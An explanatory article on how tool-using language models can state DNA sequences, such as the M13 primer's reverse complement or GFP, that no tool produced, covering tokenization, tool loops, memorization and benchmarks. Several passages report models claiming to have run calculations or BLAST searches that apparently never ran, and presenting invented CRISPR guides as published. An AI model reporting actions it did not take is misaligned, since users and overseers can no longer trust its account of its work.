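# Why tool-using language models can state computed-looking DNA sequences that no tool produced

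## What it means for a DNA sequence to come from a tool

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by writing text. Many can also call outside tools, such as a search of a sequence database or a short script on a server. A model combined with such tools is usually called an agent. The DNA sequences in an agent's answers sometimes come from the model rather than a tool, though a biologist using the agent will tend to assume that a tool produced them. A sequence written by the model can look exactly like a program's output, and it may still be correct. No published study appears to have counted how often agents write such sequences, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of data, models without tools, and older models.

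Suppose a user asks an agent for the reverse complement of the M13 forward primer, GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT, and the agent answers "I computed ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC". The sequence is correct, which is easy to check by hand, but the answer doesn't show whether the agent ran any code. The agent could have given the same sequence if a script had returned it, if the model had worked it out without a tool, or if the model had seen it often enough in training to reproduce it. The word "computed" helps little, because a model that worked out the sequence by itself did, in a fair sense, compute it.

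### Letters, strands and the reverse complement

A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Its two ends differ chemically and are called 5′ ("five prime") and 3′ ("three prime"). By convention, people write the letters from the 5′ end to the 3′ end. In the double helix, two strands lie side by side and run in opposite directions, with A always facing T and C always facing G, so the sequence of either strand determines the other. Reversing one strand's letters and then swapping A with T and C with G gives the opposite strand's sequence from 5′ to 3′, which is called the reverse complement.

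Reversing the M13 primer gives TGACCGGCAGCAAAATG, and swapping each base for its complement then gives ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC. Someone who forgets to reverse gets CATTTTGCTGCCGGTCA, which has the right length and the right number of each letter, and looks just as much like DNA as the correct answer.

A primer is a short single strand that sticks to a matching site on a longer piece of DNA and gives a copying enzyme a place to start. This one is common. The UCDNA Sequencing Facility gives it to users free of charge, a core laboratory at the University of Utah lists the same seventeen letters, and the supplier's sheet USBio's *Oligo, Forward Sequencing Primer M13 (-20)* recommends it for sequencing fragments in the M13mp and pUC vectors, which are carrier DNAs that hold the fragment under study. The primer sticks to these vectors because they contain its reverse complement, ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC, so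 a sequence file that prints that strand will include it. A model may well have seen both the primer and its reverse complement in training.

### How a model writes seventeen letters

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes tokens as frequent fragments of words. The word "microbiome", for example, may be one token or two depending on the model (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026, *A practical risk framework for large language model use*). DNA is cut up the same way, and one token may hold several letters. The model therefore usually does not receive the primer as seventeen separate letters, and the places where the sequence is cut have no biological meaning.

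All the text the model can read when it chooses its next token is its context: the instructions, the user's question, what the model has written so far, and any earlier tool results that are still present. From the context the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t-1))

where x_t is the token at position t and the bar means "given". In words: how likely is this token, given all the tokens before it? The software then picks one. It can take the most probable token or, as *AdaSD* (2025) also sets out, draw one at random according to the probabilities, often after some adjustment to them. It appends the chosen token to the text and the calculation starts again, now with one more token to the left of the gap. This goes on until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, an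 identity that *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out in full:

p(x_1, ..., x_L) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × ... × p(x_L | x_1, ..., x_(L-1))

A language model answers questions the same way. In the textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models*, the model receives a string that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A: Charles". The most probable next token is "Darwin", and choosing it answers the question.

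The formula gives the probability of a candidate token given the earlier tokens, and has no term for where the candidate comes from. Say the model has written ACTGGCC and the token GTC now has a probability of 0.98. The probability may be that high because a tool result a few lines earlier contains ACTGGCCGTC, because the model learned the continuation in training, or because the network has computed the complement from the primer in the question. In every case the output is GTC, with no label for its origin. Sharpton and colleagues make the same observation about factual claims in general. They say that one mechanism produces both the accurate claims and the fabricated ones, and that the model gives no reliable signal that separates them.

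A language model generates the words "I computed" the same way it generates the letters that follow them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inner workings of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it did arithmetic. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in the network. The model did calculate 36+59, using one path through the network to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to determine the last digit. Yet when asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. So a model can compute without a tool, but its description of how it reached an answer may not match what it did. The model studied is now old, and Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of what the network does, so the researchers could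 have missed a calculation in the cosine example.

Even when the visible text does not show where an answer came from, the network can keep some trace of how the answer arose. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked where the answer had come from. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document is about the capital of France or of Canada, but it names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. The researchers then took the numbers that the network had stored while processing the question and answer, and copied them into another run where the question and answer had the same wording. In every case, the model then named the source from the run that supplied the numbers, although the document in the receiving run had not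 changed. The experiment used only runs in which the model had initially named the expected source, so it does not measure how often such reports are right.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues gave nine models passages that either had or probably had not been in the training data, and tried to tell the two groups apart. Scores based on the probability the model assigned to the passage's words did little better than chance (0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores based on comparing the network's internal states with and without the passage were higher, at 0.71 to 0.95. Yu and colleagues stress that this method does not establish which source any single answer used. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models, when asked, could mostly tell a word they had been shown from one they had produced, while the material was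 still in the context. One small model did no better than chance. Neither study involved DNA or tool calls, and a biologist reading a reply in a chat window cannot see the network's internal states.

### One tool cycle

A tool call begins as text too. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of labour bluntly: "The model never runs anything on its own." The running falls to the harness, the software that surrounds the model, executes its tool calls and puts the results into its context. With the M13 primer, one full cycle goes like this:

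1. The harness sends the model the user's question along with a description of the available tools, for instance one that takes a string of DNA letters and returns its reverse complement.
2. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and an argument, here GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT. It writes the primer out again to do so. Nothing has run yet.
3. The harness recognises the call, runs the code with that argument and receives ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC.
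4. The harness adds this string to the context as a tool result and starts the model again.
5. The model either writes another call or writes its answer, token by token, with the tool result in view.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop. It also explains that by default the model may make no calls, one or several, though a developer can force it to make one. OpenAI's own servers run some tools, so the developer's program never handles those results, but the model still writes the answer.

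In the last step, the model normally writes the seventeen letters afresh; the harness does not paste them in from the tool result. Anthropic describes this step as Claude analysing the result to craft its response. Because ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC appears a few lines up, the right tokens are extremely probable, and the model will nearly always copy a string this short correctly, but it is still predicting the letters. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) excludes tool outputs when counting the tokens a model has generated, because the execution environment produced them. By that rule, the letters in the tool result come from the environment, while the same letters in the answer come from the model. A developer can build a harness that inserts the stored string directly, which would be sensible for a gene of several thousand letters, but this takes extra work and the standard loop does not do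 it.

*GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early system for genetics, shows the whole cycle in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. It connected Codex, an OpenAI model now long outdated, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information and to BLAST, a program that searches them for sequences similar to a given one. A loop runs the model one token at a time. When a special arrow symbol appears, the loop pauses the model, fetches the last web address in the text, appends the raw result and lets the model continue. When a blank line appears, the loop ends and extracts whatever the model wrote after "Answer:". The user receives that model-written text, while the raw database result stays in the prompt.

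The tools made a large difference. On two tasks that ask which chromosome or species a stretch of DNA belongs to, GeneGPT averaged 0.66, while the web-connected Bing chatbot available at the time scored 0.00. When Jin and colleagues sorted the remaining errors by hand, one category covered wrong or missing calls, and another covered cases where the model failed to extract the answer from a result that contained it. The model can therefore fail either in calling a tool or in reading its result, even when the tool itself works correctly.

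The cycle can also fail to start. A model may write something that resembles a call but that the harness never executes, as happened in *AgentAM* (2026). It may also write a call and its final answer in one go, so that the episode ends before the call runs, as in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026). Neither paper concerned DNA. In other cases, the model has no tools to call. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied logs from a public chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and gave the models no tools. Users still asked it to execute code or open web pages. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations that rested on such a mistaken expectation, and some of its other replies carried on as if it had done what the user wanted.

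### Four origins, and why a correct answer leaves them open

A sequence that a model states can arise in four ways. It is *derived* if a tool computed or retrieved it from the right input and the model copied it into the answer unchanged. It comes from *unaided computation* if the model worked it out from letters in its context, either in visible reasoning or silently. It is *recalled* if the model reproduced it, correctly or not, from patterns learned in training. Well-known laboratory sequences like this primer are likely candidates for recall. It is *invented* if the letters look plausible but match neither a tool result nor a real record.

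"Derived" is the most demanding of these, because it is a claim about a chain of events. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a record of a tool call should contain: which tool the agent chose, which arguments it passed, what the tool returned, and how the output affected later steps. For the M13 answer to count as derived, the tool must have run on the user's exact primer, because a script given the primer with one A missing will return the correct reverse complement of the wrong primer. The letters in the reply must also match those in the tool's result.

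These origins can overlap. A model could recall the first half of a sequence and guess the rest. When a sequence is as familiar as this one, the tool's result matches the training data letter for letter, so even after a successful tool call it is unclear how much the model drew on each. This hardly matters in practice. If a program produced the letters from the right input and the reply repeats them exactly, a user can check each step, and it makes sense to call the sequence derived.

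Whether the letters are right is a separate question from how they came about, and all four combinations occur:

| | Correct letters | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|
| **Derived** | A script reverses and complements the primer, and the answer repeats its output, ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC | A faulty script forgets to reverse, and the answer repeats its output exactly, CATTTTGCTGCCGGTCA |
| **Not derived** | The model recalls or works out ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC without a tool call | The model writes the answer without a tool call and loses a T, ACTGGCCGTCGTTTAC |

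As the faulty script shows, using a tool doesn't guarantee a correct sequence, but it does leave code that a person can read, find the missing step in and run again. When the model gives a correct answer without a tool call, nobody has a reason to check how it was produced. This does no harm for this one primer, but the user may take the answer as evidence that the tool works and move on to a primer that a colleague designed yesterday, which no training text contains. Sharpton and colleagues recommend trying a prompt on a case with a known answer, and they add that a pass makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. With DNA, the known cases are often famous sequences that a model can give from memory, so a pass on them is the weakest evidence that the tool works.

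If a model replies "I ran a script and it returned ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC" when no code ran, the reply contains a fabricated tool result, even though every letter is right. "Fabricated" here means that the statement reports an event that did not happen, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone. Usage in the literature varies. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, label such responses "dishonest", and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) files unsupported claims of having taken an action under "Deception", although its definition requires only a claim and a lack of evidence that the action happened. A log of tool calls can show whether the script ran, but not what, if anything, the model intended.

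## Recalling a sequence or filling in plausible letters

Without a tool result to copy, a model that states a well-known sequence must rely on what it learned in training. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network to make that token slightly more probable. It does this each time the same stretch appears. The seventeen-letter M13 primer appears in papers, patents, database entries and suppliers' sheets, so training text probably contains it many times. After enough repetitions, the text "M13 forward primer (-20):" can make GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT by far the most probable continuation. The "-20" matters because several primers are called "M13 forward", and one of them has the same seventeen letters with an extra T in front.

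The weights that make the primer's sequence likely also make many other sequences likely, and the network has no separate entry for the primer that a program could look up. Some of those other sequences share a run of letters with the primer, so a model can begin writing one sequence and finish with another.

### How often a text has to appear

Most research on memorization uses ordinary prose or computer code. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested twenty open models whose training text is public. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training text, let it continue with the most probable token at each step, and counted how many of the next 32 tokens matched the original. The share of passages reproduced in full rose with model size and differed up to a hundredfold between model families. It was highest, at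 nearly 10%, for StarCoder, a family trained only on code. Passages made of common tokens were more likely to be reproduced, but models had also memorized some rare passages and failed to memorize some common ones.

An older study, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), suggests that once a passage appears five times in the training text, further copies hardly increase a model's chance of memorizing it. If that held for DNA, a model would be about as likely to have memorized a moderately common primer as the M13 primer. It may not hold, because the same study found that models were much more likely to memorize passages with predictable continuations. DNA is hard to predict, since the letters before a given base narrow it down very little. Neither study set out to measure memorization of DNA.

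Tests like these are also easier than a user's question, because they prompt the model with the exact words that came before the passage in training. Chen and colleagues found that Pythia and StarCoder models often needed only half of those words or fewer to reproduce the passage. A biologist's question may share no wording with the database page that held the sequence.

### Stored letters and predictable letters

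A model can complete a text correctly without having stored it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do whether or not it has ever seen the whole list. To separate the two cases, they train one model on a collection of texts that includes a particular string and another on the same collection without it. They then compare the two models' loss on the string, a number that is high when a model gives the string's tokens low probabilities. The second model's lowest loss shows how far general patterns alone can go. The string counts as memorized only if the first model does better than that:

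memorization score = (L_without − L_with) / L_without

Here L_without is the lowest loss of the model that never saw the string, and L_with is the loss of the model that did. The score is 0 if seeing the string gave no advantage, and close to 1 if nearly all of the second model's success depended on having seen it.

Some stretches of DNA are predictable, and others have to be memorized. Laboratories often attach a tag of six histidines, an amino acid, to a protein so that they can purify it. One way to write the tag in DNA is CATCATCATCATCATCAT. A model that has never been trained on the tag could continue the pattern after the third CAT, so the tag would score near 0. The M13 primer begins with GTAAAACG and ends with ACGGCCAGT, and no rule predicts the second half from the first. A model that reliably completes the primer must have learned it from examples, so the score would be near 1.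 Genes also contain a little predictable sequence, since nearly every protein-coding sequence starts with ATG.

Ghosh and colleagues worked with artificial languages whose grammar they controlled, and checked their results on several natural ones. By the usual measure, which counts a string as memorized once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, the most frequent of three test strings was memorized after 6 passes through the training data and the least frequent after 12. Their own measure reversed the order, because a frequent string shares more of its structure with other strings and a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) addresses the same problem by using a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge whether a completion is a simple pattern or template that needs no memorization. So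 if a model writes out a tagged gene and gets the start codon and the tag right, that is very weak evidence that the several hundred letters in between are also right.

### When memory is partial

Green fluorescent protein, or GFP, comes from a jellyfish and glows green, and laboratories use it to make cells or proteins visible. Its natural coding sequence has 717 letters, in groups of three called codons. Each codon stands for one amino acid, except the last, which marks the end. Many laboratories use a modified version called EGFP, whose makers rewrote most codons to suit mammalian cells. Near the start, the two versions compare like this:

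| | |
|---|---|
| **GFP** | AAA GGA GAA GAA CTT TTC ACT GGA |
| **EGFP** | AAG GGC GAG GAG CTG TTC ACC GGG |

Seven of the 24 letters differ, yet both lines code for the same eight amino acids.

Suppose a user asks for the natural jellyfish sequence. The model will probably begin correctly, because the openings of famous genes appear in many places where the whole gene doesn't. After TTC AC, the natural sequence continues with T and EGFP with C. If EGFP appeared more often in the training data, the model may write C. That completes a codon that fits EGFP, which makes the next EGFP codon more probable. The result can be a hybrid that codes for a working protein but matches neither record.

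Further along, the model may recall both versions less reliably. It could stop and write that it is unsure, but in the middle of a gene the most probable next token is usually more DNA. The letters then follow the general patterns of gene sequences. They come in threes, avoid an early stop codon and end with a stop codon at roughly the expected length. This account, in which the model starts correctly, drifts and then invents the rest, is an inference from how models write. No published study appears to have traced the process letter by letter in a chat model.

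There is better evidence for the last stage. The supplement to the paper *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* includes answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now outdated. The researchers asked for guide sequences, short stretches that steer the CRISPR cutting enzyme to a matching site in a gene. For the human gene EGFR, GPT-4 gave five guides and wrote that published studies had used them. BLAST matched none of them to EGFR. Both models' guides for the mouse gene TGFBR1 failed the same check, as did primers for EGFR. Claude had listed a position for each of its TGFBR1 guides, relative to the point where the cell starts reading the gene, and wrote that the guides came from the reference mouse genome.

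The five EGFR guides that GPT-4 invented all correctly end in GG, the two letters that must follow a target site for this enzyme. But the first and last guides share a run of fifteen letters, although GPT-4 assigned them to different sections of the gene. It seems more likely that the model reused letters from a few lines earlier than that such a long overlap arose by chance. The supplement presents these answers as examples of failure, so they don't show how often the models failed.

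Invented letters can also be much cruder. In *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model*, Danner, Islam and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3 8B, a small open model, with DNA and protein sequences and asked about the protein's function. In some cases the model wrote more sequence instead of answering, and some of these outputs ended in a repeating pattern.

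In the tests by Chen and colleagues, most passages scored close to zero, many others scored perfectly, and relatively few fell in between. Over a span of 32 tokens, recall therefore looks close to all or nothing rather than fading gradually. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because if a model drops one token and reproduces the rest perfectly, every later token is in the wrong position. A whole gene may cover many such spans, so a model that has stored only some of them would produce correct blocks with invented letters between them.

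### Small error rates and long sequences

A blind guess has almost no chance, even with a short sequence. If each of the primer's seventeen letters is an independent choice among four, the chance of getting all of them right is

4^-17 ≈ 5.8 × 10^-11

or about 6 in 100 billion. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes the same kind of calculation for prose. A model that picked at random from 32,000 tokens would write a given 71-token passage with a probability of about 1.4 × 10^-320, and with one more token the computer rounds the number to zero. So when a model states all seventeen letters correctly, blind guessing is a hopeless explanation. A mixture of recall and guessing is less far-fetched: a model that recalls fourteen letters and guesses three has a 1 in 64 chance of a perfect answer.

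A model that recalls each letter almost perfectly can still get a long sequence wrong. If it gets each base right with probability a, and errors are independent, it writes n bases without a mistake with probability a^n. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of writing all 717 letters of GFP correctly is 0.999^717, or about 49%. The table applies the same formula to other lengths. The accuracies are made up for illustration, because nobody appears to have measured them for chat models.

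| Coding sequence or primer | Letters | 99% per base | 99.9% per base | 99.99% per base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M13 forward primer | 17 | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Human insulin | 333 | 3.5% | 72% | 97% |
| GFP | 717 | 0.07% | 49% | 93% |
| Human BRCA1 | 5,592 | practically 0 | 0.4% | 57% |

At 99.9% accuracy per letter, about 35% of GFP copies would contain exactly one wrong letter and 16% would contain two or more, so most faulty copies would differ from the real gene in a single place. The chance of at least one perfect copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single copy is perfect. The study of book passages uses the same formula. For five attempts at GFP it gives about 96%, but the user couldn't tell from the letters alone which of the five sequences was perfect.

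The assumption of independent errors is certainly wrong in detail, because one token can hold several letters and a model that has switched to the EGFP sequence by mistake will probably continue with it for a while. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more copies intact. If a model usually recalled GFP perfectly but sometimes failed halfway and wrote random letters from there on, about 37.5% of the letters in each failed copy would be wrong. An average accuracy of 99.9% would then mean that only about 1 copy in 375 fails, so 99.7% of copies would be perfect, compared with 49% if errors were independent. The near all-or-nothing scores for prose and code suggest that clustering matters, but they don't show where DNA falls between these two figures.

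### Why a wrong base is hard to see

Any string of A, C, G and T is possible DNA, so a primer with one wrong base looks as plausible as the correct one until someone compares the two. In English, a reader notices a misspelling like "protien" at once because most strings of letters are not words.

A coding sequence allows some checks, but they miss most single-letter errors. The 61 codons that stand for amino acids can be changed by one letter in 549 ways. Of these, 134 leave the amino acid as it was, 392 replace it with another, and 23 turn the codon into a stop signal. If all the changes were equally likely, translating the DNA into protein would reveal a premature stop in only about 4% of cases. A missing letter is easier to catch, because it shifts all the later codons and usually produces a stop soon afterward. These checks can't be used on the M13 primer, because it doesn't code for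 a protein.

Even a biologist who notices a difference may take it for a real variant. Changing one letter in the GFP gene, from TCT to ACT at the 65th codon, gives a well-known version that responds to a different colour of light. If a model's answer contains this change, the model may have got a letter wrong or correctly recalled the variant under the wrong name.

### What tests with genomic questions found

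Danner and colleagues also ran a small case study with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They gave it the DNA and amino-acid sequences of three well-studied human genes and asked it to identify them and describe what the proteins do. They chose INS, the insulin gene, for its small protein, IHH for one of intermediate length and BRCA1 for one with more than 1,000 amino acids. GPT-4.1 identified both insulin sequences and described the protein correctly. It misidentified the BRCA1 sequences as TP53 and HTT, and the IHH sequences as COL1A1 and MPZ. It also claimed to have found these names through a BLAST search.

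A working BLAST search on the pasted sequences is very unlikely to have given these results, because the four proteins that GPT-4.1 named have no significant similarity to the real ones. The case study reports only the model's claim that it ran a search. If no search ran, the answer contained a fabricated tool result as well as a wrong name. All four wrong answers are well-known disease genes, whose names are likely to follow a question about a human gene sequence.

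Danner and colleagues think GPT-4.1's training data probably included the sequences, and they describe its errors as false remembering. The pattern fits partial recall, since the model succeeded on the short, famous sequence and failed on the longer ones. But three genes are too few to separate the effects of length and fame, and recognising a sequence is a different task from writing one out. In a larger test of about 30,000 yes-or-no questions about protein function, GPT-4.1 scored 0.179 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' own model, which processes sequences with specialised networks, scored 0.959.

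In a much broader study, *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,600 questions in 16 groups, put them to ten set-ups and scored 48,000 answers by hand. The models they tested are all old now. Four of the set-ups had outside sources. GPT-4o in the browser could search the web, while SeqSnap, which the researchers built on GPT-4o, and two versions of GeneGPT could query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. According to the researchers, the other six, including GPT-4o without web access and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no outside sources.

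Some of the tasks concern identifiers, such as the codes that the Ensembl database assigns to genes, and others concern the sequences themselves:

| Task | The model receives | The model must state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name conversion | An Ensembl identifier | The gene's usual symbol | GPT-4o was wrong in 99% of cases without web access and right in 99% with it |
| Human genome alignment | 100 to 150 letters of DNA | The chromosome | SeqSnap 92%, GeneGPT (full) 91%; set-ups without database access scored near zero or declined |
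| Multi-species alignment | 100 to 150 letters of DNA | The species | SeqSnap 85%, GeneGPT (full) 84%; set-ups without database access scored near zero or declined |
| DNA sequence extraction | A position on a chromosome | The DNA letters | SeqSnap 100%, GeneGPT 70% (slim version) and 35% (full version); no other set-up could do it |

Only the last of these tasks asks for DNA letters as the answer. Its prompts told every model to use the NCBI database, including models that couldn't reach it. The positions were random, so the matching letters are unlikely to have appeared often in any model's training data. The task therefore clearly shows what a database connection adds, but it provides little evidence of how well a model recalls GFP or insulin.

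Shang and colleagues also measured what they call "incapacity awareness", the share of correctly understood questions to which a model replied that it could not answer. Despite its name, the measure only counts statements in the replies and doesn't examine how they arose. It still shows useful differences between tasks. Models often said they could not answer when they had to place a raw stretch of DNA, which kept the number of confident wrong answers fairly low. They seldom said so when converting gene names, and most of them gave many false answers there. The overall score deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for an admission of incapacity.

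Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, tested the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek in January 2025, so these models too are out of date. Forero doesn't report whether any of them searched the web or ran code. Most of the tasks concern identifiers and lists of genes. The chatbots did worst at converting human gene symbols into Ensembl identifiers, with only 5% of answers correct on average. They usually gave another gene's identifier, and sometimes one that didn't exist. A wrong DNA sequence can likewise match the wrong record or no record at all. One wrong digit in an Ensembl identifier, like one wrong letter in a DNA sequence, also doesn't make it look wrong.

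In one of the two small tasks that involved DNA, the chatbots had to change every C to T in short random sequences. Gemini converted one of the four Cs in one sequence correctly, left two alone and turned the last into a G. Recall couldn't have helped with random letters, so this was a failure of unaided computation. All six chatbots wrote a script that ran and drew the requested graph of gene activity. This suggests that a model may write usable code for a task even where its memory is poor, though none of these scripts had to retrieve or transform a sequence.

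### When a familiar name switches off the default to decline

Training on text rewards plausible continuations, so it is more puzzling that a model sometimes declines to answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines why this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model used in the earlier arithmetic examples. The researchers searched for "features", patterns of activity in the network that they could match to a concept.

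They first had the model continue a plain sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, and it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked it the question as a chat assistant, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with the assistant. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened these features during the question about Jordan, the model's answers sometimes suggested doubt.

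The model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline there too. An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals for athletes and films. Manipulating those signals could make a model refuse questions about known names or make up facts about unknown ones.

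A request for the BRCA1 coding sequence could work like the Karpathy question. A huge number of texts on cancer name the gene, but far fewer print the sequence's 5,592 letters. If the name alone suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, the model would start writing the sequence and fill in plausible letters where it couldn't recall the real ones.

However, extending this explanation from people to genes is a guess. The researchers didn't trace gene names or sequences, and the answers they studied were only a word or a title long. Even for people, the mechanism described in the Transformer Circuits Thread paper is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their natural strength to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They also leave open whether the model has any real information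 about which facts it can recall, or only estimates this from how familiar a name is.

The GeneTuring results only partly fit the idea that familiar names suppress a model's default of declining. As expected, models often declined the alignment questions, which contained raw DNA and no gene name. But they answered questions that used Ensembl identifiers, though an identifier with eleven digits is hardly a familiar name. Perhaps the format was familiar enough, or perhaps refusal depends on something else. Refusals can also have unrelated causes. Claude 3 Opus declined to give guides for human EGFR on ethical grounds, then gave invented ones for the mouse gene. A better test would ask models for the coding sequences of famous genes, obscure genes of similar length and genes that don't exist. If familiar names do suppress the default, models should decline least often for the famous genes, including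 those whose sequences they cannot reproduce.

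## Working out a sequence without a tool

A model can also work out the reverse complement of a primer that appears in no training text, without running a program, by applying a fixed rule to the input. Its success rate depends on how much of the work it writes down and on how long the sequence is.

### One letter at a time

Suppose the model writes out its working for the M13 primer before it answers. It spells the primer with a space between letters and numbers the letters from 1 to 17. Then it goes from letter 17 back to letter 1 and writes down each letter's partner:

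| Position | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Primer** | T | G | A | C | C | G | G | C | A | G | C | A | A | A | A | T | G |
| **Partner** | A | C | T | G | G | C | C | G | T | C | G | T | T | T | T | A | C |

The bottom row is the answer, ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC. Each finished letter becomes part of the context, so each step only requires the model to find the next column and apply one of four swaps. The spaces help because a letter that stands alone is usually its own token.

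The model is most likely to make a mistake in the run of four As at positions 3 to 6. Because the letters are identical, only the position numbers show whether it has copied three of them or four. If it skips an A, the answer will be missing a T.

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and a chat window may hide it from the user or show only a summary.

### Writing the answer at once

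If the model answers straight away, the first token of its reply must already contain the partner of the primer's last letter. The context contains no spelled-out copy to read from. For each token, the network has to find the right letters, reverse them and swap each for its partner in a single pass through its layers.

Tokens get in the way here. A tokenizer might cut the primer like this (the cuts are made up, and differ between models):

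GTA | AAAC | GACG | GCC | AGT

The network receives five code numbers, one per token, and no letters. It must have learned in training that the second code stands for three As and a C. Position 10 in the primer is the third letter of the third token, not the tenth item the network receives. The run of four As is split between two tokens, with one A at the end of the first and three at the start of the second.

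Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, tested whether the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, contains information about the letters in its input. They trained simple classifiers to predict how often each letter occurred in a string from the model's internal state at the last token. The classifiers did far better than a control trained on shuffled data, so the internal state does contain information about letters. It contained more for ordinary words than for random letters. DNA resembles random letters more than words, though the experiment didn't include any DNA. The classifiers also predicted only letter counts, whereas writing a reverse complement also requires the letters' order.

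Complementing a sequence without reversing it should be easier. Each output letter depends on the input letter at the same position, so the model can move through both strands in the same direction. It could even learn whole chunks, such as GTA becoming CAT. To reverse as well, it must start at the far end of the input, work backwards as it writes forwards, and reverse the letters within each token. The reply may also be split into tokens at different places. If the input ends with the tokens GCC and AGT and the reply starts with the token ACTG, that token combines the partners of all three letters in AGT with the partner of the last letter in GCC.

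No published study appears to compare the two operations on the same sequences. The closest evidence comes from *Chaining thoughts and LLMs to learn DNA structural biophysics* (2024), in which Ross and Gopinath fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, on DNA problems. The task was to predict which bases would pair between two strands of 10 to 25 bases. The model was right 7.4% of the time when it answered directly and 77.4% when it wrote out the neighbouring bases step by step. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when it first wrote the reverse complement of one strand, which let it compare both strands from left to right. Ross and Gopinath suggest that comparing strings that run in opposite directions may be inherently difficult for a network that processes text in one direction.

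In the same paper, however, a version of the model trained only to return reverse complements reached 98.4%. Those strands were short, and the researchers' software asked the model again, up to 20 times, whenever an answer had the wrong length or invalid characters. A lost letter therefore usually led to another attempt, which a user in a chat window wouldn't get.

### Accuracy on short sequences

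Hou and colleagues designed SubTokenTest to measure how well models handle the letters inside tokens, and one of its ten tasks uses biological sequences. The model must write the complement of a DNA or RNA strand, or convert a protein between the one-letter and three-letter codes for amino acids, so that PRO-MET-ASP becomes PMD. An answer scores only if every letter is correct. The prompts include the pairing rules, and Hou and colleagues mention no tools in their published set-up. Software generates the sequences, so a model is very unlikely to get an answer right by recalling it.

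The task never asks for a reversal. For the M13 primer it would accept CATTTTGCTGCCGGTCA, which a user who wanted the reverse complement would have to reject. These are the results for most of the models, all of which now have newer successors:

| Model | Fully correct answers | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0% | 1,555 |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 485 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,150 |
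| o4-mini, low effort | 86% | 1,447 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 2,358 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 98% | 3,768 |

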